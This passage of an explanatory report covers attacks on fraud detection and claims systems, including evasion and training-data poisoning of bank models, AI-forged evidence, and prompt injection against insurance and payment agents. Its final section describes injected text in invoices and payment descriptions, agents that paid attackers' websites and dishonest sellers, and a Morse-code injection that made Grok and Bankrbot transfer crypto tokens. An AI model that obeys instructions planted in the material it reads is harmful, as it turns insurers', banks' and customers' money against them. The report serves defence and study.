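| Second | 24 of €1,300 | €1,700 | 24/100 = 24.0% | 24/124 = 19.4% |
| Third | 32 of €1,700 | €2,100 | 26/100 = 26.0% | 26/132 = 19.7% |

By the third retraining, the thief has stolen €96,400 in 68 transfers. Without retraining, 68 transfers of €900 would have brought in €61,200, so the poisoning gained the thief an extra €35,200. The attack depends on wrong labels. If the first 12 victims had complained in time, the bank would have labelled those transfers as fraud, and the score for €1,300 would have risen to 34/112, or 30%.

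Real models have a second weakness, which doesn't depend on retraining. Many use features such as whether the customer has paid the receiving account before. Once the first fraudulent transfer goes through, the thief's account is no longer new, and the same model may rate the next transfer as less risky.

### A simulated attack with real bank data

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of this loop and extends Carminati and colleagues' evasion attack. It again uses two sets of real bank transfers, from 2012–13 and 2014–15, and adds artificial frauds and a small set of real ones, bringing the share of fraud to about 1%.

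Researchers trained six fraud detection systems on the earlier part of the 2014–15 data and simulated two months of attacks on the rest. Each system caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but only 12% to 21% of the transfers it flagged were fraudulent. The bank retrained the systems every one or two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight.

As in the earlier study, the attacker used malware to order transfers from victims' accounts (30 in this case) and first tested each transfer on a substitute, an XGBoost model trained on the 2012–13 data. If the substitute rejected a planned fraud, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again, giving up when the sum was no longer worth stealing. About nine in ten planned frauds never reached the bank. A greedy attacker raised the amounts quickly after each retraining, a conservative one raised them slowly, and a third raised them at a moderate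 pace.

The researchers also varied what the attacker knew about the bank's system. An attacker who knew neither the model nor its training data stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the system and strategy, even though the bank eventually detected the fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule gave no consistent advantage. An attacker with full knowledge stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231, and the bank detected none of the fraud.

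Paladini and colleagues then tested a defence based on adversarial training. Before each retraining, the bank creates artificial frauds from randomly chosen honest transfers. It keeps their amounts and times, which a thief can imitate, and replaces details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the recipient's account and the customer's network address. A provisional model scores the artificial frauds, and the bank adds those it classifies as honest to the training data, labelled as fraud.

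The table gives the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, across the three strategies with retraining every two weeks. The active learning system combines a random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual transfers. The support vector machine separates fraudulent from honest transfers with a straight boundary.

| System | No knowledge, no defence | No knowledge, defence | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, defence |
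|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |

The paper's summary says that the defence reduces the stolen money by "up to 100%". With retraining every two weeks, it reached 100% for XGBoost in four of the six combinations of strategy and limited knowledge, and for the random forest in one. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the reduction was between 18% and 84%, and the bank still failed to detect the fraud against any victim. In one test of the active learning system, the defence increased the theft by 32%, from €46,622 to €61,491. (The paper's introduction wrongly lists this figure among the reductions.)

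The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. If that fraud gets through, later ones are harder to stop, and in some tests the weekly theft grew faster with the defence than without it. The artificial frauds are made in much the same way as the attacker's, and the researchers leave testing against adaptive attackers to future work. Even the attacker with full knowledge kept the same basic method. The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

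The simulation probably overstates the attacker's gains in one respect, because victims never report a fraud that the bank has missed, so every successful fraud stays in the training data as an honest transfer for two months. The paper has no run without retraining, so it can't separate the theft due to poisoning from the theft due to evasion alone. The closest comparison is between the two retraining schedules, and the choice of schedule mostly made no substantial difference. The exception was the neural network attacked with full knowledge, where weekly retraining raised the theft from €461,355–€555,422 to €728,843–€913,697.

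### Corrupting the labels directly

An insider who can edit the training data can weaken the model itself instead of having to get each fraud past it. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of a million insurance claims and trained a random forest on the result. They report that the share of fraud it caught fell from 88% to 47%, and its precision from 79% to 38%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites the drop in fraud caught as confirmation that random label errors can cause severe mistakes in financial models.

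These results need caution because the reported figures are inconsistent. With 47% of fraud caught and a false positive rate of 2.8%, an accuracy of 74.5% is possible only if about 45% of the claims are fraudulent, but the reported precision implies that about 3.5% are. The experiment is also weak evidence about outside fraudsters, who can't change an insurer's labels.

There is still little research on slower poisoning of fraud models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, lists gradual poisoning over several training cycles as a topic for future work and names fraud detection as one of the applications at risk.

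### Detecting probing and poisoning

The simplest defence against probing is to limit the number of attempts from each card, device or network address. An attacker can get around this by using more of them. At three attempts per card, 100 queries would take 34 cards and 1,000 would take 334. The limit still makes an attack more expensive, and switching cards makes the model's responses harder to interpret because each card has a different history.

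Monitoring traffic across all cards can help with this. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which concerns language model services, explains that each query used to copy a model may look plausible on its own, while the suspicious pattern builds up over a window of requests. A payment firm could look for an unusual cluster of payments just above and below its threshold. But a patient attacker could spread the payments over several months, so that they make up only a tiny share of the traffic in any window.

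Links between accounts, such as a shared phone or address, can reveal that many identities belong to one group. Some fraud detectors use a graph neural network, which scores each claim partly by the claims connected to it. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated gangs that add fake claims, with connections chosen to make their existing frauds look honest. The researchers used 122,792 real medical insurance claims and planned the attack on a simpler substitute model. After the attack, three specialised detectors missed between 19% and 27% of the gangs' frauds, up from about 16%.

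Choi and colleagues assumed that the gang could see the whole network of claims and some of the labels, but few outsiders could see that much. In a separate test on fake news articles, larger groups did more damage, though they could also add more fake articles. The most resistant detector's miss rate rose from 16% to 28% for the smallest groups and from 29% to 56% for the largest. A gang could instead avoid links altogether by using a separate phone, address and bank account for each identity, but this would cost more.

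A bank can guard against poisoning by waiting until the dispute period ends before it uses a paid transfer as an example of honest behaviour. In the invented example above, this would give the first 12 victims time to complain before the model learned from their transfers. However, the model would also take longer to learn honest customers' new habits. Waiting doesn't help against frauds that no one will ever dispute, such as a padded repair bill or payments between accounts that the same gang controls, and a gang with many identities can produce many of these.

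The bank can also check new data against a model it already trusts. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies models that predict how an environment responds to actions. It describes a detector that flags records far from a trusted model's predictions, and it favors screening data before training because monitoring afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes another method, which removes training records that reduce the model's accuracy.

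Neither check is well suited to detecting frauds that imitate the victim's normal behaviour. Paladini and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors against their attack and found no consistent benefit. In the invented example, a single missed fraud of €900 would lower the score for €1,300 only from 22% to 21.8%, which is too small a change for a check on individual records to detect.

Comparing whole models is more promising. The bank could run each retrained model and a trusted earlier one on the same set of past cases, then examine every type of transfer that the old model blocked and the new one accepts. In the example, this would reveal the €1,300 transfers after the first retraining. The bank should keep the same earlier model for several rounds of retraining, because each small change may look harmless on its own. But honest customers change their habits too, so the longer the bank keeps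 the old model, the more innocent differences its staff will have to check. An attacker who spreads frauds over many kinds of customer and transfer makes each change smaller and easier to mistake for an innocent one, though the poisoning then takes longer to become profitable.

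## Can insurers detect altered scans and AI-made photographs or documents?

An insurer often decides a claim without seeing the damaged car or the patient. It relies on a photograph, a scan or an invoice, which a dishonest claimant can tamper with. The right check depends on whether the claimant has altered the image to fool a particular AI model or forged what it shows.

A tuned image contains tiny, usually invisible changes that mislead one model but rarely a doctor, so an expert's opinion can counter the attack. A good forgery, such as a photograph with an added dent, can deceive both people and software. To detect it, insurers need evidence about where the photograph came from or whether the accident happened.

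### Scans tuned to fool a diagnostic model

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of tuned scans in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a version of which later appeared in *Science*. They trained three classifiers on public data to recognise diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They then altered the test images with projected gradient descent, the step-by-step method described earlier for records. In the white-box test they computed the changes on the target model itself, and in the black-box test they computed them on a separately trained network of the same design.

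They also tried a visible patch, computed to mislead the model wherever the patch appears in an image. As a control, they used an ordinary patch cut from the image that the model had classified most confidently. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Images | Unaltered | Invisible changes, white-box | Invisible changes, black-box | Computed patch, black-box | Ordinary patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
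| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.9% | 78.5% |
| Chest | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 9.7% | 92.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 67.5% |

The black-box figures are for an attacker who knows the target's design. Finlayson and colleagues consider this realistic because nearly all the most successful medical image models are adapted from one of a few standard networks. Clinics also take images in fixed positions with fixed exposure, so an attacker's changes don't have to work under different lighting or from different angles, as they would on a road sign.

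An altered scan should not fool an expert when the diagnosis is clear. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a fraudster could instead alter borderline images, on which even specialists disagree. In their example, an insurer requires a model to confirm that surgery is necessary, and a dermatologist alters borderline images so that the model always confirms it. A reviewer who opens one of these files sees a mole that might well be malignant and has no reason to object. The insurer might still notice that the model confirms surgery in far more of this dermatologist's borderline cases than in other dermatologists'.

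Insurers could also have a motive to alter scans. For example, official rules might require an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease. If the insurer handles the images, it could adjust the mildly positive ones so that the model classifies them as healthy, and pay for fewer operations. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a third party could process the raw images to prevent either side from altering them.

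They also suggest that imaging devices store a hash of each image as soon as they produce it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel gives a different code, so an insurer could check whether a submitted scan is the one the machine made. This would expose all the invisible changes in the experiment, but not a patch fixed to the camera's lens, because the patch would already be in the picture when the device computed the hash. A person who looked at the picture would probably see the patch.

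### The mammogram experiment

Amerirad and colleagues found a similar weakness in the mammogram classifier described earlier. Its accuracy fell from 0.959 on unaltered images to 0.691 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.005, and to 0.512 when the limit was 0.010. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.010 is one per cent of the brightness range. A trained observer would be more likely to notice larger changes.

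The experiment's design makes these figures hard to rely on. The researchers had only 116 images and rotated them to create more before training the network. If one copy of a mammogram goes into the training set and another into the test set, the network can score well by recognising the breast rather than the tumour. The usual precaution is to divide the patients into training and test groups before making any copies, but the paper does not describe doing this.

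The twelve reported accuracies suggest that the test set included rotated copies. They all match a whole number of correct answers out of 123, no smaller test set fits them all, and there were only 116 original images. The paper doesn't say whether every copy of each test image was kept out of the training set. If some were not, the starting accuracy of 0.959 may be too high.

An accuracy of 0.512 is also less dramatic than it looks, because a program that always answered "benign" would score about 0.55 if the test set had the same mix of benign and malignant images as the originals. The figure counts malignant images classified as benign as well as benign images classified as malignant, but a fraudulent claimant would want only the second kind of error.

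This casts little doubt on the vulnerability. Finlayson and colleagues did divide their retinal and chest images by patient, and their attacks did even more damage. But neither paper reports a real claim in which someone altered a scan to fool a model, and both attacks require the image in digital form and a good substitute for the insurer's model. A claimant with a phone and an image generator can forge a photograph with much less effort.

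### How well people recognise AI-made evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested the kinds of pictures people submit in everyday disputes, including car damage, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. Each of 136 volunteers then judged 20 pictures, half of them genuine.

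The volunteers were right 64.8% of the time. For car damage, they accepted 27.8% of the AI-made photographs and rejected 38.0% of the genuine ones. A claims handler with the same error rate would wrongly suspect more than a third of honest drivers. The volunteers rejected even more of the genuine receipts, 51.3%.

Volunteers recognised 93.0% of the pictures generated by Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about as many as they would have by guessing. Slower answers were less accurate, with the fastest fifth right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%.

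Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The models never rejected a genuine photograph in 800 judgements, but they recognised only 32% to 58% of the AI-made pictures, and on average 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An insurer that screened claims with such a model would rarely flag a genuine photograph but would miss almost every good fake. Adding a second model would help little because the four tended to miss the same pictures, but a human reviewer would help more because people's errors were largely unrelated to the models'.

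The models in this test date from late 2025, and both they and the generators have improved since. The volunteers had no forensic training, so experienced claims handlers might do better. On the other hand, every fake was an entirely new picture, whereas a driver could photograph their own car and have a generator add a dent, leaving the number plate, the street and most of the car genuine.

Small edits to documents are already hard to see. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a test using more than 3,000 receipts and forms in which GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image generator, had replaced details such as totals and dates. People recognised the fakes 50.1% of the time.

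### Software that looks for traces of forgery

Forensic programs look for statistical traces that people can't see. Some estimate whether an AI generator produced the whole image, while others, called localisers, mark edited areas. Both kinds can work very well on the types of forgery they were designed for, but insurers also need them to work on images from new generators and on files that claimants have compressed or resized.

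Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six whole-image detectors on 545 ordinary photographs, 545 photographed documents and AI-made versions of each. With the threshold set to pass 95% of genuine documents, the detectors caught between 5% and 59% of the AI-made ones. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 invoices were AI-made, the best detector would flag 59 of them and 495 genuine invoices, so only about 11% of the flagged invoices would be AI-made.

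Four of the six detectors, including the best three, caught fewer fakes among documents than among ordinary photographs. Much of a document is blank paper, which carries little evidence, and many detectors examine only a square from the middle of the image. Fu and colleagues found the traces were usually stronger where the text was dense. Training their own detector on the densest part of each image instead of the centre raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 79.1%. Training it on documents raised accuracy further, to 85.3%.

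Those averages come from a larger test with 17 sets of images, each half genuine and half AI-made, so guessing would score 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. Two detectors scored above 95% on documents made by Seedream 4.5. On documents made by GPT-Image-2, however, those two and six others scored between 47% and 52%. Even the detector trained on documents scored only 60.6% on photographed documents edited by Google's Nano-Banana-2.

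Detectors did even worse on files that had never been on paper. On digital documents edited by Nano-Banana-2, the document-trained detector scored exactly 50%, and one existing detector was wrong more than 80% of the time. This matters to insurers because garages and clinics often send their invoices as PDFs.

Developers tend to report better results. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that its detector is 95.77% accurate on GPT-Image-2 pictures. Fu and colleagues did not test this detector, so its accuracy on receipts and invoices could be quite different.

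Localisers also do worse on new kinds of forgery. TruFor, a widely used localiser that can also score whole images, had a ROC AUC of 0.96 (0.5 is guessing) on an older benchmark. When *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested it on 4,061 receipts and forms in which AI tools had changed the numbers, it scored 0.751. It scored 0.599 in the GPT-Image-2 test that ChannelNews describes. DocTamper, which specialises in documents, fell from 0.98 on forgeries like those in its training data to 0.563 in the *AIForge-Doc* test and 0.585 in the GPT-Image-2 test.

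### Regeneration, resizing and compression

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) shows that detecting an edited photograph depends heavily on how the forger saves it. When a generator adds a dent to a car door, it usually redraws the entire picture, slightly changing pixels everywhere. The forger can submit this regenerated picture, or cut out the new dent and paste it into the original photograph.

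The table shows how accurately three localisers marked the edited area. The F1 score combines the share of marked pixels that were edited with the share of edited pixels that the localiser marked, and 1 is perfect. For the last two columns, the researchers doubled the pasted images in size and then shrank them again, using either ordinary resizing or Real-ESRGAN, a free AI upscaling program.

| Localiser | Edit pasted into original | Whole picture regenerated | Pasted, then ordinary resizing | Pasted, then AI upscaling |
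|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| MMFusion | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| TruFor | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

Ordinary resizing did little damage to the traces, but AI upscaling removed most of them. A forger could upscale an image deliberately in seconds, and an honest customer could do it by accident when using an app to sharpen a photograph.

Whole-image detectors have the opposite weakness. They can recognise a regenerated picture but consistently fail on pasted edits, so Mareen and colleagues left them out of the tests on those edits. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) concludes, from 30,000 matched sets of images, that such detectors rely on traces across the whole picture. An insurer therefore needs both kinds of detector, since a forger can submit either a regenerated picture or one with a pasted edit.

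Using both still leaves gaps. Of 17 whole-image detectors, 11 did well on pictures from older generators, but only four of those 11 stayed above a ROC AUC of 0.8 on every set from the newer FLUX.1 models. One of the four, PatchCraft, had the highest average, at 0.95, but scored about 0.5 after the pictures were upscaled with AI.

Retraining a detector helps with generators its developer already knows about. When Mareen and colleagues trained TruFor on regenerated pictures from several generators, its average F1 score on such pictures rose from 0.14 to 0.75. When they trained it on only one of the generators, it did well on that generator and poorly on most of the others. An insurer would need to keep retraining its detector as claimants moved to new tools.

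Compression can be just as damaging. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which many earlier detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 95, a mild setting. Claims apps and messaging services often compress photographs more than this. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, uses the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between benchmark scores and performance in real use.

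A low forensic score is weak evidence that a photograph is genuine. A high score doesn't prove fraud either, because running a genuine photograph through an AI enhancement tool can also set off a detector. An insurer would do better to respond to a high score by asking for the original file or inspecting the car than by refusing the claim.

### Checking whether a document adds up

A forged document may look perfect but contain inconsistencies. In *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from the detection company Scam.AI, the clearest sign of an AI-made receipt was bad arithmetic, such as a subtotal that did not match the items. The generator drew the digits as shapes without calculating the totals. A program can instantly check the sums on a long receipt, which people are unlikely to do.

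Zhang and colleagues asked five language models to check the arithmetic and other details of 935 AI-made and 300 genuine receipts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the effective models, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the genuine receipts. Grok 4 caught nearly every fake but flagged 90.3% of the genuine receipts, while Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. All the fakes were PNG files and all the genuine receipts were JPEGs, which may have made the task easier. A forger could also avoid arithmetic errors by editing a genuine receipt and correcting every total.

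Another Scam.AI study, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested three experienced loan reviewers. Software had changed the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents to create files for three fictitious applicants. Each reviewer checked one applicant's file without knowing that it was forged.

Only 14 of their 132 judgements, or 10.6%, cited real evidence of the forgery, and all 14 concerned mismatched identifiers. The reviewers also complained that some statements looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. Their success depended on how easily they could see a contradiction:

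| Contradiction in the identifiers | Judgements | With real evidence of forgery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within one document | 23 | 9 |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues knowingly left these contradictions in, so a more careful forger might have escaped detection entirely. The study had three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't show how often professionals catch forgeries in general. The results suggest that software should compare the identifiers, because people missed most of the contradictions.

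An insurer can write consistency checks as ordinary code, for example to confirm that an invoice's tax matches its subtotal or that a repair took place after the accident. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) adapts language models to write such checks. These checks cost little and, unlike methods that rely on forensic traces, still work after a file is compressed, as long as the text is readable. They miss forgeries whose details are consistent, and they flag honest mistakes, such as a garage's typing error.

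Identity documents are harder to forge than receipts. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that public image generators could imitate the general appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details, and concluded that people may overestimate the risk of such forgeries. A repair bill has no comparable security features, and many insurers will never have seen a genuine bill from the same garage to compare it with.

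### Controlled capture and provenance records

An insurer can control how the claimant makes a file instead of examining it afterwards. Its app can open the phone's camera, block pictures from the gallery, and send each photograph straight to the insurer with the time and location. The insurer can also ask for something hard to prepare in advance, such as a slow video around the car followed by a close-up of one wheel.

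This would stop a driver from uploading an AI-generated picture or adding invisible changes to a photograph after taking it. The driver could still photograph a screen showing a forged picture, or use a modified phone that feeds the app a stored image instead of the camera's view. A genuine photograph of an old dent, or of one the driver made with a hammer, would also pass.

Honest claimants can't always use the app. A driver may have repaired the car already, or the only picture of the accident may come from a passer-by. Hospitals produce scans on their own equipment. An insurer that accepts only live photographs will reject some valid claims, but if it allows exceptions, fraudsters can ask for them too.

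Provenance records offer a way to check files made elsewhere. A provenance record is signed information about where and how someone made and edited a photograph or document. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Tan and colleagues recommend combining it with human review and screening by language models. The process works roughly as follows:

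1. A camera that supports the standard takes a photograph and computes a hash of it.
2. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. If someone edits the photograph in software that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry describing the change.
4. The insurer verifies the signatures and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the image without recording it, the hashes will not match.

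The insurer also has to trust whoever holds the signing key, because anyone who stole it could sign a forgery. Even a valid record shows only that a particular device produced the file. A trusted camera will still sign a photograph of a screen or of a staged accident.

The most common problem is a missing record. Many cameras don't create one, and taking a screenshot or sending a picture through a messaging service can remove it. Suppose one honest photograph in ten arrives with an intact record. An insurer that treated missing records as suspicious would flag 90% of honest photographs. If it ignored missing records, a forger could delete the record showing that a generator had made the picture. For now, a valid record could justify faster payment, but an insurer can infer very little from a missing one.

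A watermark stays in the pixels when someone strips the attached information. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a system that hides a pattern in a genuine page, so that any later edit disturbs the pattern and shows where the page was changed. On 100 documents with small AI-made edits, it located the changes with an F1 score of 0.955, but the score fell to 0.319 after JPEG compression at quality 90. The garage or clinic would also have to add the watermark before sending the invoice, and a business colluding with the claimant could watermark a false invoice.

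### Comparing a claim with other evidence

A claimant may also reuse a genuine photograph, perhaps from an earlier claim or a car sales website. Reverse image search finds such copies with a perceptual hash, a code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A provenance record uses a different kind of hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes.

A forger can evade a search for reused photographs by heavily cropping the picture, mirroring it, or making a new one for each claim. The insurer may also lack access to other insurers' photographs. Matches still need checking, because a customer may innocently send the same picture twice, or a seller may have used it in an advertisement before the accident.

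X-rays and photographs of the retina or skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an insurer could therefore compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, or look for matching scans under other names. This would catch a clinic that submitted another patient's scan, but not one that altered the right patient's scan to fool the AI.

Insurers can check whether the claimed event happened by using records that the claimant doesn't control. For a hail claim, the insurer can look up the weather at that place and time. It can also confirm an invoice with the garage, or get a scan directly from the hospital instead of accepting the patient's copy. These checks don't depend on how the image looks, so they work equally well however good the forgery is.

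Checks against outside records depend on the quality and independence of those records. Hail can hit one street and miss the weather station, so an honest claim may look false. A driver with an old dent can also wait for a real storm before claiming for it. A garage that shares in the proceeds will confirm its own inflated bill. Hospital records may take weeks to arrive, and the insurer needs a lawful reason to request them.

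If the hospital or doctor is committing the fraud, a scan obtained directly from them is no safer than the patient's copy. The insurer would need a second examination by someone with no stake in the claim. That could be worthwhile before an expensive operation, but an independent inspection might cost more than a modest repair claim.

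## What changes when a language model reads the claim or makes the payment?

Some insurers now give language models part of the work on small claims to cut costs. These models can read a claim file, summarise the evidence, recommend a settlement and, if connected to a payment system, start the transfer. Firms use the term "AI agent" for a system that carries out several of these steps by itself.

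### What is live and what is a trial

Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils during power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents share the work. One plans the steps and another oversees data security. Others check the customer's cover, look for a storm that matches the claim, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. The last agent writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

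Other live tools only advise. Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* describes ClaimsGenAI, which has sorted and searched corporate claim files since mid-2024. A single loss can produce thousands of documents. The tool raised over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in its first year, but people make the decisions. Swiss Re says a significant share of these cases led to savings but gives no figure, so the tool's precision is unknown. Agents for motor and health claims were still in development when Allianz announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in January 2026.

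Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Software reads the invoice, and AI models check details such as the date and policy number. Allianz does not say whether any of these models is a language model.

Payment networks are mostly still testing purchases by AI agents. On a 2026 earnings call, Mastercard's chief executive said this kind of shopping was in its "early days", with small volumes that were rising every week (The Paypers, *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*). By December 2025, Visa and its partners had completed only hundreds of controlled agent transactions. Visa (2026) reports that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined its testing programme by November 2026.

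A few agents are already making real payments. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* describes a live pilot in which agents paid approved invoices through suppliers' websites. Worldline completed live agent payments in several European countries in the summer of 2026.

### An invoice with a note to the model

Suppose a garage sends an insurer a genuine invoice for a €640 door repair. At the bottom, the garage asks any AI system reading the invoice to end its summary with the words "drive safely". The insurer has told its language model only to extract the amount and summarise the work. If the summary ends with "drive safely", the model has followed an instruction from the garage.

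This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The request in this example is harmless, but a garage that can change the end of the summary may also be able to change the recommendation.

Prompt injection is possible because the insurer's software joins its own instructions and the invoice into one sequence of text, and the model produces its answer from the whole sequence. Developers can mark where the invoice starts and ends, and they train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But models learn this priority from examples and sometimes fail to apply it. Conventional software can keep instructions and data separate, so a properly written payment program never runs the contents of an invoice as a command.

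If a thief lowers a payment from €900 to €850, the fraud model still only computes a score, but injected text can change a language model's task. The possible damage then depends on what the firm allows the model to do. A model that can open other customers' files might disclose them, and one that can order transfers might pay the wrong account. The attacker doesn't need a gradient or a substitute model. The invoice containing the text still meets every rule about totals and dates, and a forgery check may also find nothing wrong because the invoice is genuine.

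Banks face the same problem with payment descriptions, which the sender writes. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness that their security firm, Blue41, found while testing the digital bank bunq. The tester sent a customer €0.02 with injected text in the description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could then show the customer a convincing phishing message.

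### How agents and filters perform in tests

A bad purchase by an AI agent is poor evidence of an attack, because agents make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who leaves some requirements unsaid. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that the model had not properly justified.

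*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, including dishonest ones. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these cases. Neither trick needs hidden instructions, so a prompt-injection filter would probably miss both. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks, many more than the rest.

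Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of a client's money each agent wasted, with half the spending on payment tasks and half on research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, at $21.0 of every $100, and GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, at $70.8. These figures include money spent on incomplete research answers, so they overstate what dishonest sellers took.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security firm Zscaler tested 26 models against a real malicious website, which contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Four models paid in a closed test environment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama 3. Newer models may resist this page, but its owner could rewrite it.

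A firm can put a filter in front of the agent to remove injected text. In a banking test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack to zero. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained injected text. The filter scored each sentence and removed the suspicious block, which left the agent with nothing to act on. The attacker got no money, but presumably the bill wasn't paid either, so the filter may have made the agent less useful. Such filters have generally proved much weaker against attacks adapted to them than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

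False alarms are a particular problem with invoices because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as "pay within 14 days" or "quote this reference". There seem to be no published false positive rates for filters on insurance invoices. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 invoices contain injected text. A filter that caught all ten but had a false positive rate of 1% would also flag about 100 legitimate invoices, so only about 9% of the invoices it flagged would contain injected text. An insurer would need to measure the false positive rate on its own invoices before letting a filter delay payments.

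Filters must also handle manipulation that contains no obvious command. *FinVault* (2026) is a set of safety tests for financial agents. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the original attacks, and language models produced variations on them. Some attacks impersonate an authority or appeal to emotion, as fraudsters already do with bank staff.

### Thefts so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using prompt injection to obtain an insurance payout, a card payment or a bank transfer. The known thefts involve cryptocurrency.

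In an attack reported in May 2026, someone stole about $200,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* explains that the attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it and posted the result, an order to transfer the tokens. Bankrbot, an agent that controls wallets, treated Grok's post as a valid order and made the transfer.

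The wallet also held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights. The attacker had sent it that token beforehand, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*. A developer at Bankr, the platform behind the agent, said 80% of the money had been returned. To prevent prompt injection, Bankr had once blocked its agent from acting on Grok's replies, but it had not carried the block over to the latest version. It added a new block after the theft.

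The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* describes the loss of at least $170,000 from 14 Bankr wallets, apparently in a second attack later that month. Bankr promised full compensation. Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the link between Grok and Bankrbot, but this explanation is uncertain because Yu Xian was quoting a reply written by Bankrbot.

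The malicious website Zscaler described may not have earned anything from agents. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A firm can also limit the damage injected text can do, on the assumption that some will get through. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits, including spending caps, approved payees and permitted hours, as close to the wallet as possible. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so text in an invoice cannot change them. The costs in the table are inferred from how each control works, not measured.

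| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost in speed | Cost in staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The model moving money | Misleading summaries and leaked data | Every payment needs a separate step | High if staff release each payment |
| Payment caps | A single large loss | Many small losses | Almost none below the cap | Low, for exceptions only |
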